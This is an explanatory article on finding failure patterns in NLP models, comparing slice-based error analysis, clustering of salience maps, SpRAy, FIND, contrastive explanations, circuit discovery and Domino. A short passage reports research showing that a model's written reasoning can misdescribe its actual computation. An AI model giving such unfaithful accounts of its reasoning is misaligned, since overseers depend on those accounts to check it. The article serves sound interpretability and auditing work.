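# Finding failure patterns in NLP models: slice-based error analysis compared with explaining single examples

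## What are the two ways of looking for failure patterns in an NLP model?

Natural language processing (NLP) models take text as input and return a label, an answer or more text. Error analysis examines where and why such a model goes wrong. A developer may do it before release and an outside auditor afterwards. Both mostly look for failure patterns, which are describable kinds of input on which the model errs unusually often, or is right for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. A single wrong answer is not enough to establish a pattern. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for large language models (LLMs), between a "failure case", which is one input with a wrong output, and a "failure mode", which is a recurring set of such cases with a common cause.

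An auditor can look for failure patterns top-down or bottom-up. Top-down analysis starts with many examples, groups them, and then examines individual groups to see what their members share. Bottom-up analysis starts with one example, often a puzzling one, and checks whether its explanation holds for others. The names come from *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023), which applies both methods to classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Much of the direct evidence comes from classifiers of that generation. They are far smaller than current LLMs and choose from a short list of labels, so their results may not carry over to LLMs.

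### What average accuracy hides

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property, such as movie reviews that contain a numeric rating. Overall accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, weighted by size, so a small slice has little effect on it. If a slice contains 1% of the test examples and the model gets all of them wrong, overall accuracy drops by about one percentage point.

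In natural language inference (NLI), for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided MultiNLI, a standard NLI dataset, into six slices by label and by whether the example contained a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"). The paper's BERT model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst slice. The smallest slice, entailment with a negation word, held 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. In a test set with the same proportions, a model could fail on that whole slice and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

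The gap between average and worst-slice accuracy can be wider. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT to detect toxic comments. Its accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% on the worst of 16 slices. Each slice pairs one of the two labels with one of eight demographic identities.

How much worse must a slice be before it counts? Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a condition that applies to text as well, although their own experiments used images and medical recordings:

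$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] - \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is a score such as accuracy, $S=1$ marks the examples inside the slice, and $\epsilon$ is a margin the auditor picks. Eyuboglu's team used ten percentage points for their trained models. They also require a slice to be coherent, meaning its members share a concept a person would recognise. Without that requirement the problem is trivial, because grouping all the errors together gives an uninformative slice with zero accuracy.

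Sagawa's team could form their slices because earlier work had already pointed to negation. But *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of differences between language models, points out that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter, and that metadata helps only if someone recorded the right categories.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Some failure patterns produce no errors in the test data. A shortcut is a rule the model learned that predicts the label in its data but not in the task itself. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced several shortcuts in NLI to how people made the datasets. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Negation is a quick way to write a contradiction, and many workers apparently used it.

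To see how much this gave away, Gururangan's team trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not do the actual task, but it still got 67.0% right on SNLI, another standard NLI dataset, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%.

The error rate doesn't reveal this problem, because a correct guess counts the same as a correct inference. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports an extreme case. In the NLI data studied, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled "contradiction". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever those two words appear makes no mistakes on these examples, but it will be wrong when a user supplies a true sentence containing them.

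A shortcut causes visible errors if the test data include enough examples where it gives the wrong answer, and an auditor can sometimes arrange this. Gururangan and colleagues took the SNLI test examples that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis, and rescored three NLI systems that read both the premise and the hypothesis on them. The best system's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full test set to 72.7% on these examples. Data written by an LLM can contain shortcuts too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% accuracy on SNLI's test hypotheses and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

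An LLM can write out its steps, so one way to check its reasons is to read them. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, had other LLMs grade such steps from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. In one illustration, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 to find 15% of it and still writes 12. But these grades measure only the written text, which may differ from the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through internal features that work like a lookup table, then described its method as ordinary column addition with carrying. The description left out the lookup-like features, so it was low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model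 used.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning by the model's behaviour rather than its written steps. In the paper's simplest setting, the prompt contains a hint that gives away the answer. If the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it, the reasoning counts as a shortcut, however plausible it looks.

### What one highlighted "not" can establish

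Suppose an NLI classifier predicts "contradiction" for a single example, and an explanation tool puts a very high weight on the word "not". Ebert and colleagues motivate their work by asking whether the model has learned to ignore the context whenever "not" appears.

The tool in this example produces a salience map, which is a list of weights estimating how much each token of the input mattered to the model's output. Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model splits text into. A salience map is one kind of instance-level explanation, an account of why a model gave its output on a single input.

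There are many ways to compute the weights, and Ebert's team mainly used one that Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had found to work well for BERT. Inside the model each token becomes a vector of $d$ numbers, its token embedding. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token and $f_c$ for the model's output score for class $c$. The salience of the token is then

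$$s(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{i,j}} \right)^2 }$$

For each number in the token's embedding, the slope is how steeply the score for the class responds to a tiny change in that number. The token's salience is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. With only two numbers per token and slopes of 3 and −4, the salience would be 5.

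Slopes of −3 and 4 would also give 5, because squaring removes the sign. A high weight therefore means that the score is sensitive to the token, but doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered it. The formula also describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas removing "not" from a sentence is a large change. Other formulas can give different results. Bastings and colleagues show a movie review in which this method gives the token "eastwood" the highest weight, while two other common methods, applied to the same BERT model, give it the lowest.

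One map cannot show whether a model answers "contradiction" whenever it sees a negation word, because even a perfectly faithful map covers only one sentence. Sagawa's figures allow a partial answer for one BERT model. If that model always answered "contradiction" when it saw one of the study's four negation words (which did not include "not"), it would score zero on entailment examples containing those words. Its accuracy on its worst slice was 65.7%, so it cannot have consistently ignored the context around them. A weaker bias towards "contradiction" remains possible.

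Detecting a tilt takes an intervention. A counterfactual edit is a small change to an input, made to test whether the changed part drives the output. Ravuru and Srivastava built a test of this sort for BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. An LLM proposes surface patterns, and the pipeline keeps those that correlate with a label in the training data. "Never" is a typical correlate, since the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when it is present. Another LLM then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the test measures the average change in the model's probability for the suspect label:

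$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

A clear drop counts as evidence that the model used the pattern. Of ten patterns that passed the correlation filter on MultiNLI, nine, including negation, passed this test on BERT, but only six passed on RoBERTa. The pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis failed on both models despite an odds ratio of about 10. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a given model relies on it. The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right label, and no rewrite can keep everything else about a sentence fixed.

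Current LLMs also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" and similar expressions into questions that models had answered correctly, turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?". The eight models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. The worry about the BERT classifiers was that they gave "not" too much weight, but in these cases the LLMs gave it too little, so an auditor who carried over the old suspicion would have looked for the wrong pattern.

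### Which way to search, and what to compare

An auditor looking for failure patterns makes two separate choices. The first is whether to search top-down, from many examples to one, or bottom-up, from one example to many. These terms describe only the direction of the search, so "top-down" is not another name for clustering, and "bottom-up" is not another name for salience maps. The second choice is whether to judge two examples alike by comparing their raw text, the model's internal representations of them, or explanations of the outputs.

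Most comparisons beyond simple word matching need an embedding of the whole example, a fixed-length vector that represents it, so that the distance between two vectors reflects how different the examples are. A common way to group these vectors is k-means clustering. The auditor chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centre points. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Nearest-neighbour search uses the same distances but starts from one chosen example and lists those closest to it. Ebert's team used both methods to compare explanations. They turned salience maps into vectors, then clustered them in some experiments and looked up the neighbours of single misclassified comments in others.

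The patterns a method can find depend on what it compares. For example, a negative review of a horror film and one of a cooking documentary may have little in common except the rating "3/10", but if the model relies on that rating in both, their salience maps will look much alike. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with LLMs. Embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group failures by topic, which puts different mistakes on the same subject together. To address this, they have an LLM describe each error and embed that description along with the prompt.

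Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) rely even more heavily on descriptions in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. An LLM reads each wrong answer, identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. Further LLM calls then sort the labels into a taxonomy. From roughly 7,000 failures by 83 models, they derived 17 broad categories, such as "Missing Required Element" and "Computation Error". Although the taxonomy is built from explanations of single examples, the search is top-down because the auditor sees the groups before the examples in them.

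| What the auditor compares | Top-down: many examples to one | Bottom-up: one example to many |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text and metadata | Slices defined by words and labels (Sagawa and colleagues); automatically proposed text patterns (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Counterfactual edits of one input; new variants of one test prompt (Huang and colleagues) |
| Internal representations | Slice discovery methods, which search embeddings for groups with many errors (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | Nearest neighbours in embedding space; training-data attribution |
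| Explanations | Clusters of salience maps (Ebert and colleagues); taxonomies of error descriptions (Ashury-Tahan and colleagues) | One salience map, then examples with similar maps (Ebert and colleagues) |

Two entries in the middle row don't fit it exactly. Eyuboglu's team took their embeddings from a separate model trained to match inputs with text descriptions, so the embeddings are not internal to the model being audited. Training-data attribution, which includes influence functions, ranks training examples by how much they influenced one output, but an influential example need not resemble the one being studied.

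The table also leaves out which examples an auditor analyzes, and this choice affects which shortcuts the auditor can find. Ashury-Tahan's taxonomy covers only wrong answers, so it excludes shortcuts that still yield the right label. Ebert and colleagues clustered reviews that the model had classified as negative, whether or not the model was right, so their clusters could also reveal shortcuts behind correct answers.

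## How does clustering salience maps show what a model relies on?

An auditor with 10,000 test examples has a salience map to read for each one, and can easily miss a shortcut that affects 1% of them. Ebert and colleagues used k-means for the first pass, to group texts with similar maps.

Salience maps are hard to cluster directly because each map has one weight per token. Texts of different lengths have maps of different lengths, and the tenth weight in one map doesn't correspond to the tenth weight in another. Most of the method consists of converting the maps into vectors that k-means can cluster.

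### From salience maps to clusters

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of examples, for instance those to which the model gave the same label, and compute a salience map for each.
2. Turn each map into a vector with one entry for every item in the model's vocabulary, which for BERT means about 30,000 entries. An entry holds the weight of that item in this text, or zero if the item doesn't occur.
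3. Keep the five largest entries and set the rest to zero.
4. Scale the vector to length 1, because raw weights are not on the same scale from one text to the next.
5. Cluster the vectors with k-means, or plot them with t-SNE, an algorithm that draws each vector as a point and tries to keep close neighbours close.

A word can occur several times in a text with different weights. The vector then keeps the weight with the largest absolute value. For tokens $t_i$ with weights $s_i$, the entry for vocabulary item $v_j$ is

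$$r_j = s_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \underset{i:\,t_i = v_j}{\arg\max}\ |s_i|$$

Take three short reviews that a classifier labelled negative, with invented weights:

| Review | Five tokens kept, with weights |
|---|---|
| A: "The plot is dull, 3/10" | 3 (0.8), 10 (0.5), / (0.3), dull (0.2), plot (0.1) |
| B: "Nice songs, but I gave it 3/10" | 3 (0.7), 10 (0.6), / (0.3), but (0.2), nice (0.1) |
| C: "The plot is dull and the cast is dull" | dull (0.9), cast (0.3), plot (0.2), and (0.1), is (0.1) |

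In review C the two occurrences of "dull" have weights of 0.9 and 0.6, so the vector keeps 0.9.

A's wording is closer to C's than to B's. A and C share four words ("the", "plot", "is", "dull"), while A and B share only the three tokens of the rating. But A's salience vector is closer to B's. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the products gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.95 for A and B, but only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.20 for A and C. After scaling, the similarities are 0.94 and 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no kept token in common. B and C score 0. With two clusters, k-means groups A with B and puts C in its own cluster, because the rating has the most weight in the first two maps and "dull" has the most in the third.

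The vocabulary vector has an obvious weakness. Had B given the film 4/10, its similarity to A would fall to 0.39, because the vector treats "3" and "4" as no more related than "3" and "cast". Ebert's team therefore also tried a version that multiplies the vocabulary vector by the model's embedding matrix $E$:

$$r^{\text{emb}} = r^{\text{vocab}} E$$

This gives a weighted sum of the embeddings of the five kept tokens. Two texts can now be close even if they share no tokens, as long as the tokens that mattered have similar embeddings.

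To find out what the members of a cluster have in common, the auditor averages their vectors and lists the entries with the highest means. In the toy example, the list for the first cluster would start with "3", "10" and "/". Keeping only five tokens is a convenience, since keeping every token gave similar clusters in the experiments. Some of the five are often the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of each text. In their poster, Ebert and colleagues recommend two visualisation tools, LIT and the Embedding Projector, for developers who want to try this on their own models.

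### A test with a planted shortcut

On real data nobody knows the full list of shortcuts a model has learned, so Ebert and colleagues first planted one. They started from SST2, a set of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and invented the terms COMMON, CLASS_0 and CLASS_1. They inserted one of the terms in a quarter of the sentences without changing the label. They then sampled another quarter, inserted COMMON together with one of the class terms, and set the label to match that class term. For example, "Worth the effort to watch" became negative once it contained both COMMON and CLASS_0. Because a term inserted alone did not change the label, a model had to learn that the pair decides it. The BERT model learned this and correctly labelled every sentence with a planted pair, regardless of its sentiment.

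The researchers then collected the test sentences that the model had assigned to class 0. Of these, 227 (about a fifth) contained the planted pair. The researchers wanted to see whether k-means would put those 227 in a cluster of their own.

For comparison, the team clustered the same sentences with three vectors that don't use salience. One weights each word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the predicted label, a measure of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict:

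$$\mathrm{PMI}(v; y) = \log \frac{p(v, y)}{p(v)\,p(y)}$$

Another averages the embeddings of all the words in the sentence. The last is BERT's CLS encoding, the final-layer vector the classifier uses to compute its label.

The table gives the precision and recall of the cluster with the highest precision. Precision is the share of the cluster's sentences that are planted, and recall is the share of all planted sentences that are in the cluster.

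| Vector | Precision, 3 clusters | Recall, 3 clusters | Precision, 20 clusters | Recall, 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI-weighted words | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average embedding | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| CLS encoding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Salience, vocabulary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Salience, embedding | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The PMI scores are for nearly empty clusters. With three clusters, another PMI cluster contained 226 of the 227 planted sentences, but its precision was 22%, hardly better than picking sentences at random.

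The vocabulary version of the salience vectors was perfect, and so was the CLS encoding with three clusters. The test therefore shows that clustering salience maps can recover a clear-cut shortcut, but not that the maps were needed. The CLS encoding probably did well because the model computes the label from it, so a rule that determines the label by itself leaves a strong trace there. On real data, the CLS encoding did much worse than the salience vectors at isolating movie reviews with numeric ratings. Even when the two perform equally well, salience vectors are more practical because their entries are words, unlike those of a CLS encoding, so each cluster comes with a list of words the model may be relying on.

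That list is not yet an explanation because, as Bastings and colleagues warn, input salience does not reveal interactions between parts of the input. An auditor could not tell from high weights on COMMON and CLASS_0 that the model needs both. Ebert's team knew the rule because they had written it, but an auditor would have to delete one term at a time and check whether the prediction changed.

Any errors in the maps also carry over to the clusters. When Ebert and colleagues replaced their gradient method with Integrated Gradients, another common way of computing salience, recall on the three-cluster test fell from 1.00 to 0.85. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such errors by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on strings of random tokens with random labels, so no token or position could carry information about the label. They then used six salience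 methods to pick the most important token in each string. The picks should have been spread evenly, but on ModernBERT a plain gradient method strongly favoured the first position, and Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas. On BERT, the position bias was mostly towards the end of the input.

The bias can come from the salience method, the model or the random seed used in training, so a cluster united by, say, closing words may reflect how the salience method behaves on that model. Running a different method on the same examples is an easy first check, although the results with Integrated Gradients show that an auditor can't tell from a disagreement alone which method is wrong.

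### What turned up in toxic comments

Ebert's team also trained a BERT classifier on Wikipedia Toxicity, a collection of comments by Wikipedia editors. Its accuracy was 93%, only slightly better than the 90% or so a model would get by always answering "non-toxic", since only about 10% of the comments are toxic.

A t-SNE plot of 10,000 comments showed a dense group of non-toxic ones. The researchers looked up the neighbours of a comment near the group's centre and found that all of them followed the template "redirect talk:" and a page title. These software-generated comments make up almost 1% of the training data and over 1% of the test set.

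This finding is as much about the data as about the model. A classifier can learn little about the difference between toxic and non-toxic language from comments that no person wrote, and these comments make the test set slightly easier than it should be. They didn't stand out by other means, since PMI did not link either word to the non-toxic label and the CLS encoding did not group the comments together.

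The template may also be a shortcut, but this is less certain. Ebert's team infer from the salience weights that the model treats it as strong evidence of a non-toxic comment, but they don't report editing any inputs to confirm this. One could test this by putting "redirect talk:" in front of an insult and checking whether the predicted toxicity falls.

Their other example concerns "gay", a word known to cause false positives in toxicity classifiers. The sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" got a toxicity probability of 0.85. The team clustered only the 487 test comments that mention the word. In some clusters, the comments were labelled non-toxic and their most salient tokens included "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" alongside "gay". This neutral vocabulary suggests that comments discussing sexual orientation as a topic are mostly non-toxic in this dataset.

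The usual remedy for false alarms on an identity term is to add non-toxic training examples that contain it. The clusters help show which examples to add. More comments that discuss sexuality in neutral terms would add little, because the training data already includes harmless uses of "gay" in such contexts, so the new examples should use the word in other ways. Ebert's team did not retrain the model to test this.

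### Inserting and masking the suspect words

Clusters and salience weights only suggest which words matter. Ebert and colleagues went on to test this for individual words in the toxicity classifier, using three lists:

- **Aggregated salience.** They averaged the salience vectors of all toxic training comments and took the ten words with the highest means.
- **PMI.** They took the ten words with the highest PMI with the toxic label.
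- **Identity terms.** They used a published list of 13 words such as "gay", "muslim" and "black", which earlier researchers had compiled to study unfair bias.

For the first two lists they considered only words that occur at least 20 times in the training data.

In one experiment they inserted each word at a random position in each of 10,000 non-toxic test comments. For a list $S$ and $m$ comments, the average effect is

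$$\text{change}(S) = \frac{1}{m|S|} \sum_{w \in S} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( p(x_i^{w}) - p(x_i) \right)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of toxicity and $x_i^{w}$ is comment $x_i$ with the word $w$ added. The other experiment ran in the opposite direction. They replaced the words with a mask token wherever they occurred in the toxic test comments and measured how far the probability dropped.

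| Word list | Average change when inserted | Average change when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated salience | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| PMI | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| Identity terms | +0.06 | −0.12 |

The lists chosen by salience and by PMI share five vulgar words out of ten, so the gap between them must come from the other five. The salience list adds "stupid", "idiot" and more common swear words, while the PMI list adds sexual terms, including "nipple" and "lick", that are harmless in many contexts. This fits how the scores work. A rare word can have a high PMI if nearly all its occurrences are in toxic comments. Salience is averaged over all toxic comments, and a word counts as zero wherever it is absent, so only a word that is both frequent and salient can score high. The effects of the PMI words also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.08 for the salience words.

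The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to these words, which the maps alone could not show, but it doesn't show that the sensitivity is a fault. Adding "idiot" to a polite comment may well turn it into an insult, and then a higher toxicity score is correct. An increase would be clearly wrong for the identity terms, and their average increase was small. However, the standard deviation across the 13 terms was 0.08, larger than the average itself, so a few terms could still raise the score considerably while others have no effect. The researchers also didn't test neutral words to measure how much inserting a random word changes the score, though the result for the identity terms suggests that this effect is small.

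### Earlier work on images and on parts of a model

The idea of clustering explanations came from computer vision. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers that were right for the wrong reasons. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

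Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the model. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons feeding into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. At the end, every pixel has a share of the output score, and the shares add up to that score. The gradient method that Ebert's team used measures sensitivity instead.

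The clustering procedure, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and applies spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a network and splits the network where the links are weak. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the network, indicate how many well-separated groups there are.

SpRAy found four groups among one classifier's horse images. In one group the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of portrait images and one of landscape images, it used a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from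 "car" to "horse".

The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps location by location, and resizing images of different shapes puts the tag in different places. The text version ignores location, so it treats a rating the same at the start or end of a review but misses patterns that depend on word order.

A second classifier gives a stronger reason to cluster, because SpRAy found a problem with the "aeroplane" class that the researchers had missed when they checked the classifier's heatmaps by hand for all 20 object classes. SpRAy singled out a group of aeroplane images that the model recognised partly by the padding added at the borders to make them square. The padding in these images was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the output.

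*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy with a score for how cleanly a class splits into groups, so an auditor can start with the most suspicious classes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort training images into groups for methods that correct shortcuts. Even on images, SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small.

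For text, the closest forerunner is *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), a debugging method that combined many explanations without clustering the examples. The researchers worked with convolutional networks, an older kind of text classifier, in which 30 internal features fed the final decision. They applied LRP to every training text to find the phrases that activated each feature, and displayed each feature's phrases as a word cloud. Crowd workers said which class each cloud suited. If most disagreed with how the model used a feature, the researchers switched it off and retrained the last layer.

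In one task, the model read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or a nurse. Switching off about 11 of the 30 features reduced a measure of the gap in false-positive rates between men and women from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. In a classifier trained to separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, some features responded to the names of people who happened to post there. Removing the features that workers rejected lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original data, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects.

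On abusive language, the same procedure increased gender bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so the workers reasonably judged them relevant to abuse and kept them. Under a stricter rule, one annotator rejected every feature involving gendered words, which reduced most of the bias measures but also lowered accuracy somewhat. An aggregated explanation can thus show a problem that its readers don't recognise as one.

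Workload also limits the word-cloud method. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT has 768 features before its final layer, so an auditor would have to judge hundreds of word clouds. With clustered salience maps, the auditor decides how many groups to read.

### From classifiers to models that generate text

A language model chooses each next token from tens of thousands. A salience map for such a choice mixes many questions, such as why the word is a verb and why it ends in "-ing". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, narrowed the question by asking why the model predicted one token, the target $y_t$, instead of another, the foil $y_f$. In the gradient version, the map measures how each input token affects the difference between their scores:

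$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\left( q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x) \right)$$

In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary salience map tends to highlight the last word, "from". A contrastive map explains why the model predicted "barking" instead of another word. It highlights "dog" when that other word is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

To cluster the foils, they took 500 sentences for each target word and computed a map for each of 10,000 foils in every sentence. They joined each foil's 500 maps end to end into one vector, which has the same length for every foil because the sentences are the same. They then grouped these vectors with k-means. Foils in the same cluster are words that GPT-2 rules out using similar evidence.

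For the target "he", one cluster contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "man", one cluster contained mostly inanimate nouns such as "ship", "glass" and "water". These clusters didn't just reflect word similarity, since the nearest neighbours of "she" in GPT-2's embeddings include "he", "they" and "it". The analysis also helped explain errors in which GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender. The influential words in these cases were often a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the opposite gender. That comes close to a failure pattern, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the clusters describe choices between single words.

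Longer answers from current models are harder to analyze this way. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrastive maps to real benchmark failures of small Qwen3 models. Before computing a map, they had to find the first token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They could do this for 41% of the failures in mathematics and only 17–21% in instruction following, coding and agent tasks, so clustering these maps would leave out most of the failures. Even with clean pairs, the maps were informative in only some cases.

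Some later studies also use grouping, but they group different things. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (2025) studies detectors of machine-written dialogue and combines salience weights separately for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as asking a question). In every setting tested, the resulting word lists matched the evidence behind individual predictions better than one list for the whole dataset did. *ADAG* (2026) clusters components inside Llama 3.1 8B by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and automatically generates a description of each cluster.

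Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, come closest to applying Ebert's procedure to LLMs. They represent each example as a vector with one entry for every connection between the model's components, up to about a million for Llama-3.1-8B. Each entry estimates how much that connection contributed to the answer. They keep the strongest connections, compress each vector to 20 numbers and cluster the results with k-means. They chose tasks that the models do reasonably well on, so the clusters mostly reflect different ways of reaching a right answer.

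To check a cluster, Rai and colleagues extract its circuit, the small part of the network that reproduces the model's behaviour on those examples. They then test the circuit on examples held back from the clustering. They repeat this with random groups as a control, which Ebert's experiments lack. When they clustered a mix of examples from different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task, while the random groups contained examples of more than one.

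The results were weaker within a single task. The team compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. In seven pairs, each variant's circuit failed on the other variant, which is good evidence that the model handles them differently. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven, although the researchers had given k-means the number of variants. The circuits confirmed the division clearly in four of these pairs and weakly in one, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than a random split.

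## How do slice discovery methods group a model's errors?

Salience map clustering groups texts by the words that mattered to the model, whether or not its answers were right. An auditor who mainly wants to know where a model fails can instead use a slice discovery method, an algorithm that searches for groups of similar examples on which the model performs badly.

### The problem in formal terms

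Eyuboglu and colleagues start with a trained classifier $h_\theta$, with learned weights $\theta$, and a dataset of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The dataset contains one or more slices that are not given to the method. The classifier's average score on each slice is lower than its average score on the rest of the data by more than a margin $\epsilon$.

The method has to return slicing functions $\psi^{(1)}, \psi^{(2)}, \dots$, each of which gives 1 for the examples in its group and 0 for all others. It succeeds if every hidden slice $u$ has some function $v$ that picks it out with a precision above a threshold $\beta$:

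$$P\left(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\right) > \beta$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the input and label of a randomly drawn example, and $S^{(u)}=1$ means that the example is in slice $u$. The condition concerns only precision, so a function that finds just ten of the thousand examples in a slice can satisfy it.

Nobody knows every slice in a real dataset, so Eyuboglu's team built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice they had planted. Some slices were rare subclasses. In others, the label correlated with an irrelevant attribute, or some of the labels were wrong. All the data were natural images, X-rays or recordings of brain activity, so the results don't directly show how well the methods work on text.

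### Domino and Spotlight

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu's team proposed, first embeds every input with a model such as CLIP, which places images and their captions in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of groups. Each group has a typical location in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the data most probable:

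$$\max \; \sum_i \log \Big( \sum_j w_j \; g_j(z_i) \, \big[\, q_j(y_i) \; r_j(\hat{y}_i) \,\big]^{\gamma} \Big)$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of the data in group $j$, and $g_j(z_i)$ measures how well the embedding $z_i$ of example $i$ fits that group. Of the group's members, $q_j(y_i)$ is the share whose true label is $y_i$, and $r_j(\hat{y}_i)$ is the share for which the model predicts $\hat{y}_i$, its prediction for example $i$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

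An invented example shows the effect of $\gamma$. Suppose a model has labelled a positive review negative, and the review could belong to either of two equally large groups. Its embedding fits group A a little better (0.3 against 0.2). In group A, half the labels are positive and half the predictions are negative. In group B, 90% of the labels are positive and 90% of the predictions are negative, so most of its members are errors of this type. With $\gamma = 0$, only the embedding counts and the review goes to A. With $\gamma = 1$, it goes to B, because 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 is more than 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. With a very large $\gamma$, the embedding hardly matters, and the groups approach the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of true and predicted label.

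Domino names a group by taking the group's average embedding, subtracting the average embedding for the group's most common class, and picking the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

Each setting was built to contain a planted slice. Domino recovered 36% of these slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. For natural images, Domino's top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. On the correlation slices in natural images, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that only splits the data into the cells of the confusion matrix. When a shortcut fails, it tends to produce one type of error, such as birds without sky behind them that the model labels "no bird", and the confusion matrix already separates that type from the rest.

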